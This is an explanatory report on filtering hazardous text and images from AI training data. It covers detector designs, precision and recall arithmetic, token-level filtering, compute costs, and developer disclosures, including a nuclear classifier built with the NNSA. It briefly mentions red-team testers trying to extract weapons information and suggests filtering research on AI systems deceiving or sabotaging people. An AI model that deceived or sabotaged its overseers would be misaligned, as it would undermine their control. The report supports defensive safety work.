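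The next detector used fastText, a program that learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of neighbouring words are typical of harmful documents. Pairs provide a little context, which helps distinguish "computer virus" from "flu virus". But fastText cannot connect words that are far apart, so it captures little of what a paragraph explains.

A language model can process the whole passage. The team trained a small one, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, on text labelled as harmful or harmless. They also tried a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without extra training. They gave it a "constitution", a set of written rules about what counts as harmful CBRN content, and asked it to flag documents that broke the rules.

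The last method compares how well two models predict a document. One is an ordinary language model and the other has specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document probably resembles the text it specialised in. Using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, the comparison can be written as:

score = log(perplexity under the ordinary model) − log(perplexity under the specialised model)

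Suppose a weapons document has a perplexity of 20 under the ordinary model and 10 under the specialised one. Its score is log 2, or about 0.69. A children's story might have a perplexity of 8 under both models, which gives a score of 0. Using the specialised model's perplexity alone would have flagged the story ahead of the weapons document, because simple writing is easy for any model to predict.

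Chen and colleagues made the specialised model in two ways. They trained a model further on harmful documents, and they put harmful documents in the prompt of a model that Anthropic had not trained to refuse requests.

### Scores on invented documents

To compare the detectors, the team needed documents already labelled as harmful or harmless. It had none, so it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmless documents were Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. The harmful ones were answers to questions from WMDP, a test used as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge, written by a version of Sonnet without the usual refusals.

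The team scored each detector by its F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Amazon's scan for abuse images had a precision of 0.004, so its F1 could not have been above 0.008 even if it had found every illegal image.

The prompted large model had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small trained model at 0.94. FastText and the comparison of two models scored lower. The team did not score the entity list, because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

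An F1 score also depends on what share of the documents are harmful. A detector with precision and recall of 0.96 on a test where half of the documents are harmful would have an F1 of only 0.32 on a corpus where 1 in 100 is harmful.

### Why the best detector made the filter worse

Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so the team scanned the corpus with the small trained model. They tested this model alone and with Sonnet as a second step, presumably to check what the small model had flagged. They also tested it together with the entity list, so that either detector could flag a document.

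A model trained on data from the two-step filter, which added Sonnet to the small detector, scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The small detector alone lowered the score, and adding Sonnet should have helped because it had the best F1. The slight increase may be due to chance, but a working filter should have clearly lowered the score.

As in O'Brien's two-step filter, a second check of flagged documents can only lower recall, but it is worthwhile if the documents it clears are harmless. If Sonnet was checking the small model's flags, it must have cleared many documents from which the trained model learned something about the test's subjects.

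Chen and colleagues suspect that the invented documents were too unlike real ones. A chatbot's answer to an exam question is short, tidy and about one thing, while web documents include scanned papers, forum arguments and long pages with one relevant paragraph. Sonnet was also judging text that it, or a version of it, had written, which may have made the task easier.

The result is more surprising because the experiment used WMDP questions to test both Sonnet and the trained model. Sonnet easily recognised answers to these questions in the invented documents, but removing the web pages it considered harmful did not make a model worse at answering them. The facts that help a model answer the questions must often appear in pages that don't look like answers to them.

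The team's other explanation is that harm is hard to define in a prompt. The small model learned from labelled examples, which can convey distinctions that nobody has managed to write down. Chen and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately. Scoring both detectors on the same hand-labelled web pages would help separate them. If Sonnet still did better there, unrealistic test documents would not be the reason it failed.

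#### The entity list

Adding the entity list did not consistently improve results. The team thinks the small model was already catching most of the harmful documents that contained the listed names, so any extra documents the list flagged would have been mostly harmless ones, such as news and history.

This shows only that a short list of names adds little to a classifier already trained on the subject. Lists may still be useful for weapons text. Chen and colleagues never trained a model on data filtered by the list alone, and in O'Brien's experiments a much longer blocklist did about as well alone as with a classifier.

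### Checking a detector without a reference set

Without a reference list, people have to check a detector's results themselves. Precision is fairly easy to check. Chen's team read a sample of the documents its detectors flagged and found that they contained the kind of information it wanted to remove. Recall is much harder to check, because the missed documents are scattered among everything the detector passed. If one in 10,000 passed documents is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

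Developers can search more efficiently by looking at documents on which two detectors disagree. Reflection, an AI company that releases open models, used this method to improve small classifiers that sorted 97 billion web documents into mathematics, code, science and other text. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeatedly comparing the classifiers' decisions with those of a larger model. A developer could do the same with two weapons-text detectors and give the documents they disagree on to an expert. This would still miss documents that both detectors wrongly pass, but it would test the detectors on real documents.

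Training a model on the filtered data is a more direct test because it measures whether the model knows less, which is what the developer cares about. This test exposed the problem with Sonnet. But training a new model for every version of a filter is costly, and the result is only as good as the test of the model's knowledge.

### What a 33 percent reduction means

Chen and colleagues chose the small trained model alone as their filter. They trained a medium-sized model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. They filtered a larger pool of documents so that both datasets would end up the same size.

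The unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8 percent. This is a fall of 2.9 percentage points, but the team calls it a 33 percent reduction. Random guessing scores 25 percent, and only the part of the score above that counts as knowledge:

share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model therefore kept about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing and lost one-third.

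Subtracting the guessing score makes sense, but it leaves only 8.7 points to divide by, so small errors in the scores can noticeably change the percentage. The team gives each score a margin of 0.4 points either way. If these margins are standard errors, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28 to 39 percent. Some of the 8.7 points may also come from clues in the answer options, as in O'Brien's tests.

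The filter did not significantly harm the model's performance on prose, code, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were noisier, and filtering appeared to help at some settings and hurt at others. The chemistry and biology questions are the most informative because they are closest to the removed text, and scores on them were the first to fall when the team made the filter too strict.

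A one-third reduction is useful but falls far short of removing the knowledge. The unfiltered model also contained little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about the most capable models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training could restore the missing knowledge.

They suggest using the same method on text that might teach a model to misbehave, such as research papers on how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work. Nobody keeps a reference list of such text either, and a test of factual knowledge would not show whether removing it had worked.

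### Filtering words instead of documents

All the filters described so far keep or remove whole documents. This works poorly when an otherwise harmless article contains two dangerous sentences, because the developer must either keep sentences the model can learn from or lose the rest of the article.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens because a model can learn from small passages. They point to GPT-2, an early language model that picked up basic French from scraps of the language in some of its English training documents.

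The researchers filtered out medical text instead of weapons text because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to make a model bad at medicine while keeping it good at biology, the most closely related subject.

#### Labelling the words

It would take people a very long time to mark every medical word in thousands of documents. Rathi and Radford automated this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. The procedure had four steps:

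1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature in an existing language model, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out those about medicine. After the pair discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
2. A program labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.
3. The program extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one feature. This lets it mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of the last word alone.
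4. Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier on the labels, because running the original model on the whole corpus would have cost too much.

The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because the meaning is sometimes clear only from the words that follow. For example, "virus" may be a term from medicine or from computer security.

On web pages from the same collection as the training data, the token classifier had an F1 of 0.894. A classifier for whole documents scored 0.941 but produced a less effective filter. The two scores aren't comparable, because one is calculated over tokens and the other over documents. Among the token classifiers, those with higher F1 scores did produce better filters. Chen's team found no such relationship, perhaps because it had tested its detectors on invented documents instead of web pages.

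#### Training around the removed words

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The surrounding text stays intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The team compared token and document filters that removed between 3 and 50 percent of the text. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

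The earlier figures for the largest models, a 7,000-fold loss of efficiency from removing tokens and a 30-fold loss from removing documents, measure only how well the models predict medical text, so the team also asked them questions. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On questions that required written answers, the models trained with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model. One wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not noticeably affect less closely related subjects.

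Token filtering was also harder to undo. In the largest models, restoring the ability to predict medical papers took roughly nine times as much further training after token removal as after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a much smaller advantage, between 1.3 and 2.2 times, in models with up to about a billion parameters. The two teams used different methods to decide how much text to remove, which may explain part of the difference in their results, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

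#### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions rather than answer them with nonsense. A model might need some knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

A model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it rarely refused ordinary questions. A model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the models learn to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would explain why the models had trouble telling one removed subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to block questions about one of those subjects and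 allow questions about the other would need a different method.

#### From medicine to weapons

Medical text is easier to filter than weapons text in one respect, because it is full of words that seldom appear elsewhere, while a dangerous procedure may consist mostly of ordinary chemistry. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds words related to a subject, which are not always the words that give a model an ability. They also say dual-use information is hard to filter, because the developer wants to control what users can do with it.

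The labels might be less of an obstacle, because the team's filters were only slightly worse when it trained the token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents. Weapons experts could therefore label documents, which is much quicker than marking words, and still produce a usable token filter.

### What other developers disclose

Anthropic's comparison is a research experiment, and Chen and colleagues do not say which Claude models, if any, Anthropic trained on data filtered this way. Other developers have described filters for models they released, but in much less detail.

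OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters for gpt-oss, according to *gpt oss*, the company's documentation for those models. A filter can be used for several models because it doesn't depend on a particular dataset. OpenAI has not explained how these filters detect harmful text or how much they removed.

The other step that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports, halving the biology datasets, is much less precise than filtering. If a fact appears in ten documents and the developer drops half of the dataset at random, the chance of removing all ten is about one in 1,000. The fact appears less often in the training data, but the model can still learn it. Halving a collection that contained abuse images would similarly leave about half of them in place.

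#### Moonshot and hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and promised to let anyone download it by November 4. Before the release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the text and the practice tasks it used in training, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It kept the material for general coding. Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

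| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid making open models more capable of hacking than they already were. Its model was more capable than DeepSeek's before the cuts and less capable after them.

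Moonshot may have been too late to remove more. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in later training. If so, the new model had already learned from any hacking material in the original corpus. Chen's and O'Brien's teams trained their models from scratch, so the filtered models never learned from the removed text.

Moonshot also wanted to keep its model good at coding, which limited how much hacking ability it could remove, because a model that can find ordinary bugs has much of the skill needed to find security flaws.

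#### A release without a weapons filter

Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in November 2026. In describing its data filtering, the company says it removed duplicate text, sexually explicit content and personal information, among other things. It does not mention a filter for weapons, and says it plans to add detection for individual harms.

Reflection relied mainly on training Beam to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Reflection rated the model's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks as limited, meaning that Beam adds little to the danger from comparable open models. That standard depends on what other developers have already released, so it gives a company little reason to filter more carefully than its competitors.

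Reflection also found that common quality filters would have removed about 1.8 trillion tokens of mathematics, code and science from its dataset, and it designed its own filters to keep them. This probably helped Beam's performance, but a developer would expect to find most dual-use information in this kind of technical writing. Reflection was already running classifiers on 97 billion documents, so it had much of the infrastructure for a weapons filter, but it would still have needed labelled examples and someone qualified to judge them.

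### A nuclear classifier built with the US government

Judging examples is especially difficult for nuclear weapons because the people who know which details are dangerous often cannot discuss them. To address this, Anthropic worked with government laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier screens conversations with Claude, not training text, but developers have the same difficulty judging examples of both.

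NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then drew up a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list in a form it could legally share with Anthropic, whose staff used the indicators to build the classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts based on examples from the NNSA and ran them through the classifier. It sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores agreed with the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two repeated the process. This did not require the NNSA to reveal classified information or Anthropic to hand over its users' conversations.

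Clearinghouses such as NCMEC give companies hashes of abuse images without sharing the images, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic indicators without sharing the secrets behind them. A program can compare a hash with a file directly, but Anthropic had to interpret the indicators and build a model that recognises them, so the NNSA needed to check the results as well as supply the indicators.

The NNSA could include an indicator only if describing it to Anthropic was acceptable, so the classifier may never learn to detect details that would reveal a secret if named. Hashing does not have this limitation, because NCMEC can hash any illegal image it holds, however sensitive the image is.

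In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of them. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, so even a much lower error rate could make most flags wrong.

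The classifier produced false positives in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic cleared them with a second tool that provides more context by summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught attempts to get dangerous information by Anthropic's own testers, who did not know the classifier was running.

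Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Applying the approach to training data would require more testing, because a classifier that works on questions to a chatbot may fail on textbooks and scanned reports. The NNSA could help by judging a sample of real web documents, including some that the classifier had not flagged. Chen's team had no such sample when it tested its detectors.

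## What screening costs at the scale of a training corpus

Chen and colleagues could not run their best-scoring detector on the whole corpus because it cost too much. Image screening has similar limits, but they depend heavily on the method a developer uses, and checking the same 5.85 billion images can take anywhere from an afternoon to decades.

### Downloading, hashing and comparing images

Thiel told Hendrix that he thought Microsoft's PhotoDNA service allowed five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking every link in LAION-5B would take about 37 years. The service imposes this limit, which has little to do with the algorithm, so a developer who can run the software on its own computers can go much faster. The developer then has to download each picture, compute its hash and compare the hash with the list.

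Downloading pictures is slow, but screening usually doesn't add to it, because anyone training on the pictures has to download them anyway. The free tool *img2dataset* can download and resize 100 million pictures in 20 hours on one machine, according to its PyPI page. At that rate, all of LAION-5B would take about 49 days.

Published hashing speeds vary widely. On a 2019 notebook computer, Dalins and colleagues computed MD5 hashes within 0.02 seconds for 90 percent of files, while PDQ mostly took about 0.08 seconds. At 0.08 seconds each, 5.85 billion pictures would take 15 years. But the team started a separate program for every picture and considered its timings close to the worst case. A newer version of PDQ hashes about 2,800 pictures a second on one PC processor if they are already in memory. At that rate, the same 5.85 billion pictures would take 24 days.

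How long the comparison takes depends on the type of hash. With cryptographic hashes, a program can go straight to the place in the list where a matching entry would be, so the length of the list hardly matters. At a million lookups a second, it would check LAION-5B in under two hours. LAION had already computed its hashes, so the comparison was the only one of the three jobs it had to do when it cleaned the dataset.

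A perceptual hash close to the one being checked could be anywhere in the list. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, ran into this problem when it built a tool to match images against known CSAM. Majkowski's *Computing Euclidean distance on 144 dimensions* describes the attempts to speed up the matching. Each hash has 144 numbers, as PhotoDNA's do. A simple program took 55 milliseconds to compare one hash with a million others.

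Cloudflare's engineers first tried sorting the list into groups so that the program could skip most of them. This failed because, with 144 numbers per hash, nearly all the hashes are about equally far apart, and the program still had to visit almost half of the list. They succeeded by comparing only 32 of the 144 numbers at first. If those alone differ by more than the threshold, the program can skip the other 112, which can only add to the distance. After the engineers also rearranged the data in memory, each search took 0.73 milliseconds.

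On the same processor, checking 5.85 billion pictures against a list of a million entries would take ten years at the slower speed and 49 days at the faster one. A list ten times as long would take about ten times as long to search.

PDQ hashes are shorter and quicker to compare. Lib.rs, a software directory, lists a program that checks a picture against 10 million PDQ hashes in about 20 milliseconds, or in less than one millisecond with an ordinary graphics card. At one millisecond per picture, checking LAION-5B would take 68 days. Hashing and comparing together would take one PC about three months, or ten PCs about nine days. This total is only a rough estimate, because the speeds come from the software developers' own tests on different machines, but anyone who can train an image generator has enough computing power for the job.

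### The bill for a biothreat filter

For text, it is useful to compare the computation needed for screening with that needed to train the model. Screening and training both consist mostly of arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so researchers count the operations, meaning single additions or multiplications.

O'Brien and colleagues needed 3.14 × 10²² operations to train one model with 6.9 billion parameters. Their most expensive filter, which used the blocklist and the classifier on all the data, took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83 percent as many:

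| Job | Operations | Share of the filter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Having Llama label documents | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Running the classifier on flagged web pages | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Running it on flagged documents in the final stage | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |

More than two-thirds of the total went into building the filter. That part does not grow with the corpus, and a developer can reuse the filter for the next model. The table leaves out the blocklist, which runs on ordinary processors and costs very little.

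The blocklist kept the last two rows small by sending the classifier only 8.42 percent of the web pages and 9.36 percent of the documents in the final stage. If all documents were equally long, running the classifier on everything would have cost:

6.92 × 10¹⁹ / 0.0842 + 7.77 × 10¹⁸ / 0.0936 ≈ 9.0 × 10²⁰ operations

This is 2.9 percent of the training cost, compared with 0.25 percent for running it on the flagged documents alone. The true figure is probably below 2.9 percent, because longer documents are more likely to contain two blocklist terms, so the flagged documents were probably longer than average.

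### A general rule for classifiers

The cost of other classifiers can be estimated from their size. To process one token, a language model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the model also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which costs roughly twice as much as processing the token. Suppose a classifier with N_c parameters reads a corpus of D tokens, and a developer then trains a model with N_m parameters on the same corpus:

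cost of classifier / cost of training = 2N_cD / 6N_mD = N_c / (3N_m)

| Size of classifier | Share of the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model | Share for a 100-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.3% |
| 7 billion | 33% | 2.3% |
| 70 billion | 333% | 23% |

The rule provides a check on the estimate for O'Brien's filter. The classifier, ModernBERT-Large, has about 395 million parameters, so reading all 550 billion tokens would take about 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1.4 percent of the training compute. That is half the first estimate, as expected if the flagged documents were about twice as long as the average.

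The size of the corpus cancels out only if the developer trains on everything the classifier screens. Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect, so screening for hazards takes less computation after the other filters have run. Some quality filters keep academic writing at a higher rate, which may raise the share of hazardous text in what remains. A larger share of the classifier's flags would then be correct.

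#### Why Anthropic used a small model

The rule shows why Chen and colleagues could not run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their best-scoring detector, on everything, even though Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models. A classifier as large as the model in training adds a third to the compute needed for training. They were training medium-sized research models, so running a much larger model over their data could have taken more compute than the training itself. Sonnet also had to process its written rules along with each document, although a developer can save and reuse some of that work.

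The team's other detectors needed far less compute. FastText used orders of magnitude less than even the small trained model, and matching names used the least.

A large model is practical as a second step, checking only the text flagged by a detector that uses little compute. If the detector flags 1 percent of the text, a 100-billion-parameter model can check that portion with about 5 percent of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Compute was therefore no obstacle to using Sonnet this way, but in Chen's experiments adding Sonnet made the filter worse.

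The rule favours companies that train the largest models. A one-billion-parameter classifier would need 3 × 10²² operations to read 15 trillion tokens, about as many as O'Brien's team used to train a model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate that the largest training runs use around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same scan would add 0.006 percent to the computation for a run of that size.

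### Operations and GPU-hours

Developers pay for the time they use a GPU, whether or not it is busy. O'Brien's filter looks much more expensive by this measure. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,632. The filter therefore used 18 percent as many GPU-hours as training, though only 0.83 percent as many operations.

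The GPUs must have spent most of that time waiting or working inefficiently. Even if the day and a half covered all the computation counted for the filter, each GPU averaged only about 25 trillion operations a second, compared with 558 trillion during training. O'Brien and colleagues do not explain the difference. Some of it may come from moving tens of millions of documents on and off the GPUs, which may also have sat idle while ordinary processors searched for blocklist terms. The team had little reason to optimise a job that finished in two days and produced data for training several models.

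A larger project screened its text more efficiently. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text and a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The developers had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores. Running the classifier on the whole collection took 6,000 H100-hours, or about three days on 80 GPUs. At the speed of O'Brien's training runs, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 426,000 GPU-hours, so the scan would add 1.4 percent to the GPU time.

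FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores quality rather than hazards, but a hazard classifier of the same size would take the same compute to run. Running Llama on all 15 trillion tokens would have taken about a million GPU-hours even at training speed, roughly 170 times as many as the small classifier took.

### Human review

Human review is the most expensive part of an image scan if people check every match, as Amazon eventually did for its 1.1 million. Reviewing abuse images also harms the reviewers. Dalins and colleagues estimate that Australian police see known material again hundreds of thousands of times a year because their software has not recognised an altered copy.

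Checking every flag by hand is impractical for text. O'Brien's blocklist flagged about 35 million web pages, and checking them at a minute each would take one person about 290 years of full-time work. The weakest version of the filter removed only 0.94 percent of the corpus, but reading those pages would still take more than 30 years.

Developers can read a sample of the flagged documents instead. Reading a thousand takes about 17 hours at a minute each and is enough to estimate the filter's precision to within about three percentage points. A sample is sufficient because nobody reports the documents to the police, and wrongly deleting one does little harm. Most of the expert work is choosing and labelling the examples, which has to happen before the scan.

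### Scanning again when the list grows

A scan can find only files that are on the list when it runs. The IWF first sent LAION 1.5 million hashes in February 2024, and 11 links matched. In March it sent a longer list of 2.2 million hashes that covered more categories, and the number of matching links rose to 18. LAION had saved the hashes of its pictures, so the second check only required comparing them with the new list.

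Hashes for 5.85 billion pictures would fit on one ordinary disk, taking up 94 gigabytes with MD5, 187 with PDQ and about 840 with PhotoDNA. A developer that saves them has to compare only the new entries when the list is updated. If the 317,101 files that the IWF added in 2025 were all images, comparing them with LAION-5B at Majkowski's speed would take one processor about 16 days. Checking them for exact matches would take less than a second at a million lookups a second.

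A developer who saved neither the pictures nor their hashes would have to download them all again. About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so many of the pictures used in training could no longer be checked.

Text is harder to scan again, because a new classifier normally has to process the whole corpus. FineWeb-Edu's classifier uses an existing, unmodified model to turn each page into an embedding, then applies a simple formula to the embedding. A developer who saved the embeddings could look for a new hazard without processing the whole corpus again, by training a new formula with a tiny fraction of the original 6,000 GPU-hours. This would work only if the embeddings captured the difference between the hazard and ordinary science, which general-purpose embeddings may not do.

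### Finding a hazard after training

The surest way to remove a hazard from a finished model is to train it again on clean data. For O'Brien's team, that would have taken another 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100s. This is about five times the GPU time of the filtering run and 120 times as many operations. Filtering first therefore saves GPU time on average if it has more than about a one-in-five chance of avoiding a second training run. If the filter used GPUs as efficiently as training does, the chance would need to be only about one in 120.

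Developers can reduce the amount of retraining a late discovery requires by saving copies of the model during training. O'Brien's team kept one from before the final stage, which used 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. If a hazard turned up only in that stage's data, the team could restart from the saved copy and repeat one-eleventh of the training, or about 1,400 GPU-hours. Using the riskiest sources last therefore makes sense, because a hazard found in them would require the least retraining. Many developers already save scientific papers for the end of training because doing so improves the model.

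Retraining from scratch is hardly realistic at the largest scale, because a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 250 million GPU-hours at the speed of O'Brien's GPUs. Retraining also doesn't remove models that other people have built from the original. Thiel thought there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and nine days after his report came out, he knew of no developer that had withdrawn a model because of it.

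### Useful data lost

Hazard filters discard much less than the quality filters developers already use. O'Brien's strictest filter removed 8.42 percent of web pages, and Re-LAION-5B lost 1 or 3 percent of its pictures, depending on the version. Three of the rules used to build FineWeb, such as dropping pages with too many very short lines, removed about 22 percent of the tokens. The filter used to make FineWeb-Edu then removed more than nine-tenths of what was left. With the same amount of training, models trained on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb improved from 33 to 37 percent accuracy on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

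Mohri and colleagues argue that discarding text will eventually make models worse. They took random samples of Common Crawl, the public web archive, containing between 670 million and 10 billion tokens. They trained models on the full samples and on filtered versions, repeating the data as long as that helped. On the smallest sample they tested five common filters, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. Small models did better with filtering. But models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, predicted ordinary text better when trained on the full sample than on any filtered version.

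The computation needed to reach that point rises quickly with the amount of text. A one-billion-parameter model had to go through the smallest sample about once before the unfiltered version did better, and through the largest about ten times. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that for the 240 trillion tokens in a large collection of Common Crawl text, training without filtering would become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate is 2,000 times the computation used in the largest training runs. This is a bold extrapolation, because the collection is 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

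Even if correct, the result is only a weak argument against hazard filters. Mohri's filters removed at least half of the text, while a hazard filter removes a few percent. The study also measured how well models predict text in general, whereas a hazard filter is meant to make a model worse at one subject. Still, the result suggests that developers will lose more by filtering in the future. A developer with more text than it can use loses almost nothing by deleting 8 percent, because it can use other text instead. Once computing power outgrows the supply of text, the developer cannot replace what it deletes, and a more precise filter becomes worth paying for.

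Another of Mohri's experiments suggests that large models may also be harder to protect. The team added web pages with their words shuffled, and the larger models still learned something useful from them. A large model might likewise learn some of the contents of a badly scanned paper that a classifier fails to recognise.

### Costs compared

The figures in this table come from different datasets and show only the rough size of each cost. The row on biological sequences uses the protein data from Maiwald's experiments.

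| Method | Computation | Data lost | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes, already computed | Under two hours for 5.85 billion pictures | 0.00004% of LAION-5B | Clearinghouse staff grade each entry once |
| Perceptual hashes | About three months on one PC for 5.85 billion pictures, after downloading | Under 0.06% in Amazon's scan, despite a loose threshold | The same grading, plus a check of each match before reporting it |
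| Excluding biological sequences by label | Almost none | 0.11% of entries for viruses that infect people | Experts choose the groups and update the list |
| Blocklist alone | Very little, on ordinary processors | 8.4% of web pages | Experts choose example documents; someone checks a sample |
| Blocklist, then a small classifier | 0.83% of the operations in training, but up to 18% of the GPU-hours | 0.94% of web pages with a high cut-off, more with a low one | Experts choose and label examples; someone checks a sample |
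| Small classifier on all the text | N_c / (3N_m) of training; 6,000 GPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens | Depends on the cut-off | Experts choose and label examples; someone checks a sample |
| Large model with written rules on all the text | A third of training or more, if it is at least as large as the model in training | Unknown, because Chen's team could not afford to try it | Experts write the rules; someone checks a sample |
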